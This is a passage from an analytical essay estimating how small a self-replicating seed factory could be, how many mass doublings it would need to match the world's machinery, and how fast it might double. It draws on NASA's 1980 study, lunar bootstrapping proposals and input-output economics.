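| All machines, vehicles and other goods | 13 Gt | Everything outside buildings and infrastructure in 2016, including furniture and printed matter |
| Industrial plant | 30 to 200 Gt (extreme limits 5 and 482 Gt) | Machinery plus factories, power stations, pipes and similar structures; industry's share is assumed |
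| Everything built | 1,100 to 1,400 Gt | The in-use material stock, from the 2016 figure to the one for 2022 |

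## How small could a seed factory be?

Nobody has built a seed factory, so the seed mass in the formula comes from engineers' proposals. Most of the proposed masses are between one and a hundred tonnes. They aren't all comparable, because some designers added up the masses of listed machines and others picked a round number. Most of the lighter designs would also need outside parts for years.

### The 100-tonne lunar factory

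The upper figure, 100 tonnes, comes from NASA's 1980 summer study. Freitas and Gilbreath explain that this was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed on the Moon. It also lay between an earlier figure of 433 tonnes for a self-copying interstellar probe and estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for lunar factories that would copy only part of themselves. Robert Frosch, who ran NASA at the time, had already mentioned the figure in public. The team also thought a definite weight would make an unfamiliar idea easier to grasp.

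There was a technical reason too. When the team specified the equipment, many subsystems turned out to be close to the smallest size at which their designs would work, so a much lighter factory would need different machines. For example, the plant that dissolves minerals in hydrofluoric acid has to weigh at least about a tonne, and the design already used two of 1.25 tonnes each.

The team then estimated how much each of the eight subsystems would have to weigh for the factory to make 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year.

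| Subsystem | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Assembly, warehouse, transport and repair | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Total | 63 to 146 |

Since 100 tonnes lies inside the range, the team concluded that the design was at least tentatively feasible, but stressed that the numbers were crude. Nearly all the uncertainty is in two rows. The high estimate for parts fabrication is about 150 times the low one, and the low one can't include the three tonnes that the team listed separately for making electronics. Such a wide range is worse here than in any other row, because fabrication makes the parts for everything else.

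The power estimates vary just as widely, from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts (MW), with a nominal value of 1.7 MW. The seed would unfold into a disc 120 metres across under a canopy of solar cells. In full sun the disc receives about 15 MW, so cells that convert 11 per cent of the light would supply the nominal 1.7 MW. No solar cell could get 11.5 MW from the same area. With the same cells, a factory at the upper end would need a canopy nearly seven times as large, which would increase the 22 tonnes in the table.

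Five paving robots would spend the first working year melting lunar soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight. The seed's 100 tonnes include the robots but not the floor they lay, so the fair target for its doublings is the mass of the world's machinery.

The team also drew up a variant of the plan in which each factory builds three copies, one after another rather than all at once, and then stops. Nine rounds produce 326 factories, compared with 512 if none of them ever stopped.

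### Lighter designs

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, reduce the weight by not requiring the first machines to copy themselves. Their first shipment to the Moon would weigh 7.7 tonnes and contain a two-tonne power station, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers, five small excavators and three humanoid robots that people steer from Earth. Every hour, this equipment would take in 20 kg of soil and turn out 4 kg of parts.

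The first refinery can make only weak mixed alloys, so the second generation of machines has to weigh 2.5 times as much as the first to do the same job. Each later generation makes better materials and more of its own electronics, until the sixth needs nothing from Earth. If the printers run at full speed, a total of 41 tonnes has to be landed from Earth, and the industry ends up weighing 40,000 tonnes. At half speed, 12 tonnes are enough, but the industry ends up weighing only 156 tonnes.

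In the slower version, the industry stays at around 100 tonnes for several generations before it becomes independent. Metzger and colleagues take this as agreement with the NASA study on the mass at which growth can take off. Starting from 12 tonnes instead of 100 adds three doublings, but those would be slow and rely on help from Earth, so 100 tonnes is the fairer starting point for steady doubling even in this plan.

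The landed mass depends heavily on how fast the robots assemble machines. In the full-speed version, it rises from 41 tonnes to about 83 if assembly takes three times as long, and falls to about 12 if the robots work three times as fast. The team calls its assessment very rough. It also considers a human presence highly desirable early on, as does *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), and a staffed outpost would add to the 12 tonnes.

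In 1995, the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a version for deserts on Earth. Their machines, called auxons, are 10 to 30 cm long and run along a grid of electrified ceramic track. Some scrape up dirt, some carry it to ovens that separate out the metals and silicon, and others make and fit the parts for more auxons, track and solar panels. Freitas and Merkle put one auxon at about 20 kg, which would make it by far the lightest proposal if it could copy itself, but only the whole colony can do that.

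*Robot, Build Thyself*, Bass's magazine profile of the two men, gives the colony's starting size as a football field, or about 5,000 square metres. The design has roughly one auxon for every ten square metres, so the field would hold about 500 of them, together weighing 10 tonnes. If ordinary solar panels covered the field, they would add 50 tonnes at about 10 kg per square metre. Without the track and the ovens, the colony would weigh about 60 tonnes, close to the low estimate for NASA's factory.

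Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has used several figures for the mass of a self-replicating factory. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016) uses a one-tonne seed as an example to work out launch costs. Landing it on the Moon might cost $2 billion, or $2 million a kilogram, but after it had made a thousand copies the cost would be $2,000 per kilogram of machinery. The one tonne is a convenient round number, not a total from a parts list. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) describes a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it starts copying itself. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) assumes a mature factory module of 20 tonnes that draws 2 MW, about six times as much power per tonne as NASA's nominal figure.

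| Design | Mass at the start | Mass when it can copy itself or do without supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Ellery's cost example | 1 tonne | 1 tonne, by assumption |
| Staged lunar industry | 7.7 tonnes, then up to 12 or 41 in total | Around 100 tonnes or more |
| Ellery's growing seed | 10 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Factory module | Not stated | 20 tonnes |
| Desert auxons | About 60 tonnes, plus track and ovens | The same, if the design works |
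| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes (63 to 146) | The same, apart from a few difficult parts |

Several designs weigh about 100 tonnes by the time they can sustain themselves. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later lunar proposals build on the NASA study and may have kept its figure.

### Closure by mass, by parts and by information

Closure is the share of its own parts and materials that a self-replicating system can make for itself. The share depends on whether one measures by mass or by number of parts. Suppose a machine weighs 1,000 kg and has 1,000 parts, and a factory can make 200 of them, mostly castings, plates and shafts, which together weigh 960 kg. The other 800 are small bearings, sensors and electronic components. The factory has 96 per cent closure by mass but only 20 per cent by number of parts, and it can't finish the machine without the other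 40 kg of parts.

Even full closure by both measures might not be enough. Freitas and Zachary (1981) distinguish between making every kind of part, making enough of each, and making them fast enough. A seed with one small lathe might be able to make every kind of shaft in its design but take ten years to make all the shafts it needs.

For raw materials, they measure closure by how much lunar soil the factory has to process per kilogram of product:

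extraction ratio = share of the element in the product ÷ (share in the soil × extraction efficiency)

The soil of the Moon's dark plains is 13.2 per cent iron but contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper. If the factory recovers 93 per cent of each, a product that is 30 per cent iron needs 0.30 ÷ (0.132 × 0.93), or about 2.4 kg of soil per kilogram. If the product is also 1 per cent copper, it needs about 750 kg of soil per kilogram. Importing the copper would avoid almost all the digging.

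Freitas and Zachary calculated how much soil a factory would have to process per kilogram of product for three lists of elements. A factory that used 84 elements in the proportions of American industry would need about 3,000 kg. With a list of 28 elements the figure is about 1,600 kg, and with the 18 elements in the lunar factory's own design it is 45 kg. All three pass 90 per cent closure at between 2 and 14 kg. Supplying the last tenth of the material multiplies the soil required by ten to a thousand, so Freitas and Zachary suggest that importing 5 to 10 per cent might be cheaper. Lackner and Wendt kept to ten common elements for the same reason.

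Each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, and some of those may need yet more machines. Suppose every kind of part brings in, on average, q new kinds that the factory can't already make. A design that starts with 1,000 kinds then ends with 1,000 × (1 + q + q² + …) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − q). That is 2,000 kinds if q is 0.5, 10,000 if it is 0.9, and 100,000 if it is 0.99. If q is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. Nobody has measured q for a real design, and when q is close to 1, a small error in it greatly changes the estimated size of the factory.

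Information is easier to supply in one way, because every copy of a factory can use the same description. The NASA team estimated that a full description of its factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Decisions are harder to supply. Metzger and colleagues expect operators on Earth to steer the early robots despite a 2.5-second delay, but they want nearly full autonomy by the sixth generation. Decisions made by people are also an import, and if every 100 tonnes of machinery needed one operator, 5 Gt would need 50 million operators.

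### What a small import share adds up to

Studies of space manufacturing from around 1980 estimated achievable closure at 90 to 96 per cent by mass, which leaves 4 to 10 per cent to import. Those studies looked at factories that make other products, so the figures may be optimistic for a factory that has to make itself.

A system that imports 4 per cent of its mass must keep importing that share as it grows. To match the world's 5 Gt of machinery, it would need about 200 million tonnes of imported parts (0.04 × 5 Gt). At 10 per cent, it would need 500 million tonnes. Replacements for worn-out parts would add to these totals.

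| Share of mass imported | Imports to reach 100,000 tonnes | Imports to reach 5 Gt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 tonnes | 500 million tonnes |
| 4% | 4,000 tonnes | 200 million tonnes |
| 0.5% | 500 tonnes | 25 million tonnes |
| 0.05% | 50 tonnes | 2.5 million tonnes |

The lower rows roughly match the later stages of Metzger and colleagues' plan. Electronics make up about 5 per cent of their first shipment by mass. Their third generation makes 90 per cent of its own electronics, which would cut imports to about 0.5 per cent, and their fifth makes 99 per cent, which would cut them to 0.05 per cent. They found that without this progress, the mass launched from Earth grows exponentially along with the industry.

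Launch costs rule out the upper rows for a lunar factory. Metzger and colleagues cite an expected launch price of at least $1,500 per kilogram to low Earth orbit, and landing one kilogram on the Moon requires putting about four into orbit. At that price, landing 200 million tonnes would cost about $1,200 trillion, or roughly ten years of world economic output.

On Earth, delivering parts is cheap, but someone still has to make them. If the rest of the world can supply a million tonnes of parts a year, a system that imports 4 per cent of its mass can add at most 25 million tonnes a year, however fast its own machines could copy themselves. Once it reaches that limit, it adds the same tonnage every year instead of doubling at regular intervals, and would take about two centuries to reach 5 Gt. A high import share is therefore tolerable for the first dozen or so doublings but not for the last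 ones, unless the suppliers grow as fast as the system does.

### Could a complete factory fit in 100 tonnes?

The strongest reason to doubt that a seed factory could be small is that the only industrial system known to make all its own machines is the world economy, whose machinery weighs about 5 Gt. Today's machines depend on long supply chains, and many of the plants in them work well only at a large size.

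Furnaces are hard to shrink because molten metal loses heat through its surface. At a tenth of the size in every dimension, a furnace has ten times as much surface for each tonne of metal, so the melt cools about ten times as fast. Refineries, rolling mills and bearing works have minimum sizes for other reasons. A complete seed would have to include every plant it needs, even one used for an hour a week. Ellery rules out a chip foundry, because one costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 different processes, and considers computers built from relays or vacuum tubes instead. By this reasoning a complete seed might weigh 100,000 tonnes or a million, and the published designs look light because they leave out most of the supply chain.

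Freitas and Zachary, who designed a seed factory, write that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown. Georg von Tiesenhausen, a member of the NASA study team, and Wesley Darbro argued in a separate 1980 NASA memorandum that a finite set of machines must be able to make every machine part, because there are only so many kinds of part and one machine can make several of them. Their argument is correct, but it also applies to the world economy, so it doesn't establish whether the set weighs 100 tonnes or a billion.

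Experiments are far from settling how small a seed factory could be. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer often described as self-copying, can print only its own plastic parts. Its metal rods, motors, electronics and sensors come from elsewhere, and a person assembles it. Ellery regards the electric motor as the key missing part, since lathes, drills, pumps and vehicles are all built around motors. His group's first printed motor had too much friction between its plastic parts. A metal version worked but turned only about once a second, and the group moved on to a conventional design. By 2024 he could report that printing a motor was possible, which is real progress but on only one component.

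The first reply to the objection is that a seed doesn't have to make everything the world makes. Much of the world's machinery weaves cloth, harvests wheat or prints newspapers, and the seed needs none of it. It can also use one size of screw where industry uses hundreds, and only a handful of alloys. Ellery estimates that ten basic materials could supply every function of a robotic spacecraft, with some salt from Earth for the chemistry. This narrower range of machines, parts and materials is probably the best reason to think a seed could be far smaller than the world economy. But industry uses many special materials because they work better. The weak alloys in Metzger and colleagues' second generation make each machine 2.5 times as heavy, so a copy takes 2.5 times as much material.

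Designers can also shrink the machines. A workshop that weighs 6 tonnes would weigh about 50 kg if every dimension were a fifth as long, because mass falls with the cube of length. Tools moving at the same speed would cross each part in a fifth of the time. Small machine tools work, but they make only small parts, and heat loss is still a problem in a smaller furnace. The NASA team found several subsystems already close to their limits at 100 tonnes, so shrinking probably helps more with cutting and assembly than with chemistry.

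The owners could also buy the parts that are difficult to make in advance. With imports at 4 per cent of mass, a 100-tonne stock is enough for 2,500 tonnes of new machinery, which takes a 100-tonne seed through 4.7 doublings. By then the system might be large enough to include plants that were too large for the seed. If a furnace needs 1,000 tonnes of equipment around it, that equipment is ten times the mass of the seed but less than half the mass of a 2,600-tonne system. The growing factory could add such plants one at a time, much as Metzger and colleagues propose for the Moon. This makes a small seed more plausible, but the system would still have to reach nearly full closure at some point, and nobody has worked out at what mass it could.

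The range of one to a hundred tonnes is therefore an assumption taken from proposals. A one-tonne seed needs 6.6 more doublings than a 100-tonne one to reach the same mass. If the critics are right and a complete seed weighs a thousand times more than NASA's, it needs ten fewer doublings. Such a seed, at 100,000 tonnes, would weigh about as much as a large aircraft carrier. Present rockets could not land it on the Moon, but on Earth it would be only a fifty-thousandth of the mass of existing machinery.

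## How many doublings does it take?

A 100-tonne seed has to grow 50-million-fold to weigh as much as the world's 5 Gt of machinery. That takes log₂(50,000,000) ≈ 25.6 doublings. The seed weighs 3.4 Gt after 25 doublings and 6.7 Gt after 26. A one-tonne seed needs 32.2 doublings to reach the same mass.

All the other counts use the same calculation, with target masses from the material-flow studies and seed masses from engineers' proposals. The figures for industrial plant are a range because nobody knows how much of the world's building stock belongs to industry.

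| Target mass | 1-tonne seed | 10-tonne seed | 100-tonne seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery (5 Gt) | 32.2 | 28.9 | 25.6 |
| All machines, vehicles and other goods (13 Gt) | 33.6 | 30.3 | 27.0 |
| Industrial plant (30 to 200 Gt) | 34.8 to 37.5 | 31.5 to 34.2 | 28.2 to 30.9 |
| Everything built (1,093 Gt) | 40.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 |

One of these is easy to check by hand. 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion, so forty doublings of one tonne give about 1,100 Gt, almost exactly the stock that Wiedenhofer and colleagues found for 2016. A fraction of a doubling multiplies the mass by less than two. For example, 0.6 of a doubling multiplies it by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Carrying the masses forward from 2016 to 2026 adds about half a doubling to the figures for machinery and for everything built.

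### What a wrong mass would change

A tenfold difference in either mass changes the count by 3.3 doublings, the gap between neighbouring columns, and a twofold difference changes it by one. Estimates of how much the world's goods weigh mostly differ by closer to twofold than tenfold. In the comparison by Streeck and colleagues, about 80 per cent of the global estimates for particular end uses lay within a factor of 2.4 of each other, or 1.3 doublings. Few studies have estimated the mass of the world's machinery, but estimates for China's machinery differed by a factor of only 1.1, or 0.14 of a doubling. That is encouraging, though it rests on a handful of studies of one country.

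The 5 Gt figure would have to be very wrong to change the count substantially. For a 100-tonne seed to need only 20 doublings, all the world's machinery would have to weigh about 0.1 Gt, or 13 kg per person, which is impossible because about 0.4 Gt of metal goes into new machines every year. For the seed to need 30, machinery would have to weigh 107 Gt, or 13 tonnes per person, nearly as much as all the iron and steel in use per person in the EU. Even reaching the 15 Gt that Hertwich and colleagues calculate for equipping everyone like an American would take the seed only 27.2 doublings.

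The seed mass is much less certain because nobody yet knows how light a working seed factory could be, though whoever builds one will know what it weighs. Reducing the seed from 100 tonnes to one tonne adds 6.6 doublings, nearly as many as changing the target from the world's machinery to everything built, which adds 7.8. If a complete seed had to weigh 100,000 tonnes, it would need only 15.6 doublings to match the world's machinery.

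### Does equal mass mean equal industrial power?

Outproducing the world's industry depends on what the machines can make, and their weight is only a rough guide to that. Existing machines produce much less than they could. Gorodnichenko and Shapiro (2011), in *Using the Survey of Plant Capacity to Measure Capital Utilization*, combined the operating hours that American factories reported to the Census Bureau between 1974 and 2004 with data on each factory's capital. By some measures, the average workweek of manufacturing capital was as low as 55 hours out of a possible 168.

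A system that ran day and night would get about three times as many hours from each machine as existing factories do. It could then match their output with a third of the machinery, which saves 1.6 doublings.

The 55 hours probably understates how long the average tonne of machinery works. Oil refineries and car plants have a lot of equipment per worker and run long hours, because leaving expensive equipment idle costs more than paying for a night shift, while clothing factories have little equipment and mostly work shorter hours. In Gorodnichenko and Shapiro's data, averages weighted by employment were about 20 per cent below averages weighted by the value of each plant's capital, which is the better weight for comparing masses. If correcting for this raised the 55 hours by a quarter, to 69, the saving would fall to 1.3 doublings.

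The new system would not run all 168 hours either, since it needs maintenance. A solar-powered factory on the Moon would also be dark for about half of each month. Unless it could store a lot of energy, it would run for at most 84 hours a week on average, about 1.5 times the American figure, which would reduce the number of doublings needed by at most 0.6.

Economists also measure capacity utilisation, which is a factory's actual output as a share of the most it could sustain. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), a monthly statistical release, puts American manufacturing at 75.9 per cent of capacity in September 2026. That is much higher than 55 hours out of 168, because a factory that normally works one or two shifts can be at full capacity while its machines stand idle all night. Matching actual output instead of full capacity saves 0.4 of a doubling.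 This can't simply be added to the saving from longer hours, since a shift cancelled for lack of orders lowers both measures.

The age of the machines matters too. If machines last 15 years and are replaced steadily, their average age is 7.5 years, and the oldest are slower and break down more. In a growing system, at least half the mass is always younger than one doubling time, so nearly all the machines are fairly new. Their design could still be old, though, if the factory keeps copying the original.

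If the system runs round the clock for three times the hours, and its newer machines work a third faster, it would make four times as much per tonne. Then 1.25 Gt of its machinery could match the output of 5 Gt of the world's machinery, and a 100-tonne seed would need 23.6 doublings, two fewer than without these gains.

Some existing machines also make things that a growing industry doesn't need. The Federal Reserve gives consumer goods a weight of 28 per cent in American industrial production, materials 43 per cent and business equipment 9 per cent. A system that left out consumer goods would have to match only 72 per cent of the total, which would save about half a doubling. Aiming at business equipment alone would save less than the 3.4 doublings its weight suggests, because the steel and many of the parts in the equipment count as materials. These weights measure value added in one rich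 country, so they give only a rough idea of how the world's machinery divides by mass.

The same reasoning applies to the roughly 2 Gt of machinery in mines and factories. With a fourfold advantage, the system would need 0.5 Gt to match their output, and a 100-tonne seed would reach that mass in 22.3 doublings. A much lower count is hard to justify for a seed of that size.

A system could also match the world's machinery by mass and be much less capable. In Lackner and Wendt's desert colony, the solar panels would weigh about five times as much as the auxons. If the proportions stayed the same, a 5 Gt colony would contain only about 0.8 Gt of auxons. It would need another 2.6 doublings before the auxons alone weighed 5 Gt, which is more than the two doublings saved by a fourfold advantage. Poor materials would also add doublings. If weak alloys make each machine 2.5 times as heavy, matching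 the world's machines takes 12.5 Gt of them, or 1.3 more doublings.

More doublings can make up for heavy or slow machines, but not for missing kinds of machine. Hertwich and colleagues point out that a machine largely fixes what its owner can make with it. A stamping press in a car factory, for example, determines the type of vehicle and the material. They also note that machinery contains more precious and specialty metals than buildings and infrastructure do. A seed designed around a dozen or so common elements would avoid most of these metals, and might have no substitute for the machines that need them.

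If 5 Gt of excavators, furnaces and lathes can't make a computer chip, 10 Gt of the same machines can't either. Freitas and Zachary allow for this by distinguishing growth, in which a factory adds mass but keeps its original design, from what they call evolution, in which it becomes more complex by adding or changing subsystems. The doubling count covers only growth. Matching the world's industry would also take a good deal of evolution, which depends on design work whose progress can't be measured in tonnes.

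### Wear and diversion

Wear and sales to customers make each doubling take longer and increase the amount the system has to manufacture. Neither changes the number of doublings, which depends only on the starting and final masses.

For a system that makes p tonnes per year for each tonne of its own mass, loses w to wear and gives d to customers:

net growth per tonne = p − w − d

total manufactured = (target mass − seed mass) × p ÷ (p − w − d)

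A factory that makes its own mass every year, loses 10 per cent to wear and sells 40 per cent must make two tonnes for every tonne it gains. By the time it weighs 5 Gt, it has made 10 Gt, of which 1 Gt replaced worn-out machines and 4 Gt went to customers. A factory with no wear and no customers would have made only 5 Gt. Starting at 100 tonnes, both factories double 25.6 times to reach 5 Gt.

If wear and sales together use up everything the factory makes, it never doubles. Freitas and Merkle quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who said in 1984 that a system of robot factories in the asteroid belt would grow exponentially if it reproduced faster than it wore out. He expected the machines to recycle broken ones, which would reduce the mining, but they would still have to make the replacements.

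Diverting output from growth to other goods does affect the count when those goods belong to the target. The figure of 33.3 doublings for everything built assumes that the growing system itself reaches 1,093 Gt. But 99 per cent of the world's stock is buildings and infrastructure, which a large industry could build without becoming as heavy as they are. Suppose the system stopped growing at 100 Gt, after 29.9 doublings, and could make its own mass in roads and houses every year. It would produce the remaining 993 Gt in about ten years. This would take 3.4 fewer doublings, but if each doubling took only a year, it would be quicker to keep growing.

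### Earlier counts

Several earlier writers have counted doublings, mostly for smaller targets. The physicist Gerard O'Neill, who campaigned for space settlements, wrote in 1990 that seven doublings would be enough to industrialise the Moon and nearby space. In his plan, which Freitas and Merkle quote, a starting set of equipment weighing less than 50 tonnes grows until it can turn about 100,000 tonnes of lunar material a year into finished structures.

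Seven doublings multiply the mass by 128, so the equipment would weigh at most 6,400 tonnes and process about 16 times its own mass every year. NASA's lunar factory was supposed to make only its own mass in a year. At that rate, O'Neill's 50 tonnes would need 11 doublings to produce 100,000 tonnes a year. Part of the difference is that simple structures are easier to make than machines. O'Neill also wanted the factories to copy only their heavy, repetitive parts and get the complex, light ones from Earth.

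The number of generations in a plan can differ from the number of doublings. The NASA plan that ends with 40 factories, which Freitas and Merkle trace to Georg von Tiesenhausen, takes three generations but 5.3 doublings. Three doublings would produce only eight factories.

Freitas and Merkle give twenty replication cycles for a millionfold expansion. That would turn a 100-tonne seed into about 105 million tonnes, 2 per cent of the world's machinery by mass. Matching all of it would take another 5.6 doublings.

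The closest earlier count can be derived from the NASA team's claim that its factory could match humanity's yearly industrial output, which Freitas and Zachary put at roughly 4 billion tonnes (4 Gt). The factory makes its own mass each year, so it would also weigh about 4 Gt at that point, after 25.3 doublings. That is close to the 25.6 doublings for today's machinery, but partly by luck, since the NASA target is a year's output around 1980 and today's is the mass of machines in use in 2016. A factory like NASA's would need only 21.9 doublings to match the 0.4 Gt of metal that now goes into new machinery each year.

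Freitas and Zachary also calculate that simple doubling takes T = 1 + log₂N working years, where N is the number of seed masses and the extra year is for setting up. The online text of their paper gives the factory's output as 100 × log₂N tonnes a year, which must be a slip for 100 × N. By their formula for T, simple doubling would take about 26 working years to complete the 25.3 doublings, while pooled copying would complete the same number in 18.

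## How quickly could such a system double?

Only living things and the world economy as a whole have copied themselves from raw materials. Estimates for a seed factory therefore draw on history, economic accounts, energy calculations and biology, and they range from decades to minutes. For an automated industry using present methods, the best-supported figure is one to two years. A small seed would probably be slower at first. Estimates of months depend on untested designs, and estimates of weeks cover only the power supply.

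| Growing system | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everything people have built, 1900 to 2010 | 24 years | History |
| The world's machinery, 2000 to 2019 | 17 years | History |
| Fully automated economy, present methods | 9 to 14 months, or 15 to 26 if people consume some of the output | Input-output tables |
| The same economy with methods chosen for cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months | Input-output tables |
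| Solar power supply and the factories that build it | 10 days to a month | Energy accounting |
| Fruit flies | About a day | Biology |
| Proposed nanotechnology | About 17 minutes | Theory |

### Decades: the historical record

The world's built stock grew 23-fold between 1900 and 2010, doubling every 24 years on average. The metal footprint of machines in use grew faster, doubling about every 17 years after 2000. In China, the metal going into new machines each year doubled about every six years between 1995 and 2019.

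These rates depend on the number of workers and how much people choose to consume, as well as on what machines can do. Binder estimates that Americans consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Past industrial growth therefore doesn't show how fast machines could copy themselves if they did little else.

Output of a single product can grow much faster when demand jumps. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares yearly growth before and after several such shocks. American fighter-plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation. During it, output grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling every eight months. Growth in American tank output reached 4.5-fold a year. Production of humanoid robots now doubles every six months, but only about 16,000 were made in 2025, and most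 buyers want them for research or marketing.

A seed factory could not count on growth like this. Wartime America converted car plants and used steel, machine tools and workers that it already had. The synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with massive government funding. Denain and Rivière find that a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. A system that makes all its own parts also can't grow faster for long than its output of the slowest-growing part. The world's present output of some high-precision gearboxes is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, though they think it could grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock.

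### About a year: two quick estimates

Forethought estimates that today's factories would need about two years to make their own value in new equipment. The estimate divides the $5.4 trillion of physical capital that American manufacturers used in 2022 by the $2.6 trillion of value they added that year. (The note gives both figures in billions, which must be an error, but the ratio is the same either way.)

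Two years is the time a factory takes to copy itself. If each new factory starts work as soon as it is ready, the stock grows at 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 48 per cent a year with continuous compounding, and doubles in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the equipment also needs replacing each year because of wear, the doubling time rises to 1.8 years, close to the original two.

Forethought also takes into account that complex factories often take more than a year to build and that the calculation ignores the cost of labour, but that automated factories could run day and night and good AI management might double or quadruple their output. It settles on a doubling time of a year or less. Another weakness is that the calculation counts only the manufacturers' own capital, while factories that built more factories would also need more mines, power stations and railways. Much of the $2.6 trillion is also food, medicine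 and other goods from plants that could not make a machine tool.

The other method starts from a robot's earnings. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, as productively as the best workers, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought considers a doubling time of five months too short. Manufacturers normally spread the cost of a factory over about ten years, so the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If the number of robots doubled every year, that share would have to be about ten times larger. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks instead of a year or two. These problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of around two years, and replacing engineers and managers with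 cheap AI might shorten that to a year or less.

The method also values the robot's work at today's wages. If robots became plentiful, their work would sell for much less, although each robot would still do as much. Forethought gives this method less weight than the other. In its summary, it estimates a doubling time of about a year from both methods, but at the end of the appendix it expects doubling times "on the order of a few years".

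### The maximum self-reproduction rate

Input-output economics can include the suppliers that Forethought's first method leaves out. The maximum self-reproduction rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

Suppose an economy has only steelworks and machine shops. Making a tonne of steel a year ties up 0.4 tonnes of machinery. Making a tonne of machines a year ties up 0.75 tonnes of machinery and uses 1.25 tonnes of steel, some of which becomes shavings. To produce a tonne of machines a year, the economy therefore needs 0.75 tonnes of machinery in the shops and 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 tonnes in the steelworks. That comes to 1.25 tonnes, so each tonne of machinery makes 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 tonnes of new machinery a year. If 10 per cent wears out each year, 0.7 tonnes are left for growth. With continuous compounding:

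doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate = 0.693 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1 year

The economy reaches this rate only if it keeps 60 per cent of its machinery in the shops and 40 per cent in the steelworks. If it kept 20 per cent in the shops, they would make 0.2 ÷ 0.75 = 0.27 tonnes of machines a year for each tonne of machinery in the whole economy. After wear, 0.17 tonnes would be left for growth, so the economy would take more than four years to double. The steelworks could then make six times as much steel as the shops could use.

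A real economy has hundreds of industries, and the same balance becomes a matrix equation:

x = Ax + Dx + λBx

Here x lists each industry's output, and λ is the growth rate. For each unit of an industry's output, A gives the materials and services used up, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and B the capital tied up. A standard matrix theorem shows that one mix of industries lets all of them grow at the same rate, the highest possible λ, so the mass of the machinery doubles as quickly as its value.

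### A fully automated economy with present methods

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* solves this equation for the United States, using 2017 tables covering 398 industries and holding production methods fixed. The table below converts the growth rates in the first part of the series to doubling times in months. Each row includes the adjustments in the rows above it.

| | Today's shifts | Wartime shifts | Every hour of the week |
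|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers replace workers, at a cost | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining needs twice as much capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction takes time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume some of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Under wartime shifts, factories are staffed around the clock, with normal pauses for repairs and tool changes. In the last column, production never pauses. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between these two cases. With construction lags but no consumption, such an economy would double every 9 to 14 months.

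Replacing workers adds little to the doubling time, because robots and computers are a small part of the equipment an economy needs. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 at scale. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing labour took ten times as much computing, the doubling time with wartime shifts would rise from 11 months to 18, before the other adjustments.

Construction lag matters more. In the two-industry economy, suppose each new machine waits six months before it starts work. Machines entering service today then come from the smaller economy of six months ago, and the growth rate has to satisfy:

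growth rate + 0.1 = 0.8 × e^(−growth rate × 0.5)

The growth rate is then about 0.52 a year, so the doubling time rises from 12 months to 16. With a two-year wait it would be 26 months. Freitas and Merkle give the similar example of Fibonacci's rabbits, which wait one period before breeding, so their numbers grow about 1.6-fold per period instead of doubling.

The effective lag is usually about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, which implies a lag of roughly three months. Most factories take one to two years to build, so their lag is six months to a year. The table uses a lag of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

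Consumption makes the largest difference, and people would choose how much to consume. The last row uses a standard economic model of how people weigh consuming now against consuming more later. In his essay, Binder uses a simpler case in which the economy reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months. He expects countries and companies to reinvest most of what they make, because those that didn't would fall behind.

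Tables for 18 industrial countries gave comparable results, although their data are coarser, so the choice of country seems to matter little. The energy source matters more. An economy running on solar power with four hours of battery storage, at projected 2030 costs, would take about 18 months to double, compared with 11 for one burning fossil fuels at today's extraction costs. Four hours of storage would not power factories through the night, so the real difference would be larger.

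Binder's calculation shows what is physically possible if robots can do all the work. When Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, he wrote that Binder's analyses show that such growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the economy could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining ones. He thinks engineers would probably have automated those too by then. But 20-fold growth is only 4.3 doublings, and a 100-tonne seed needs more than 25 to match the world's machinery.

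### Does a small seed grow as fast?

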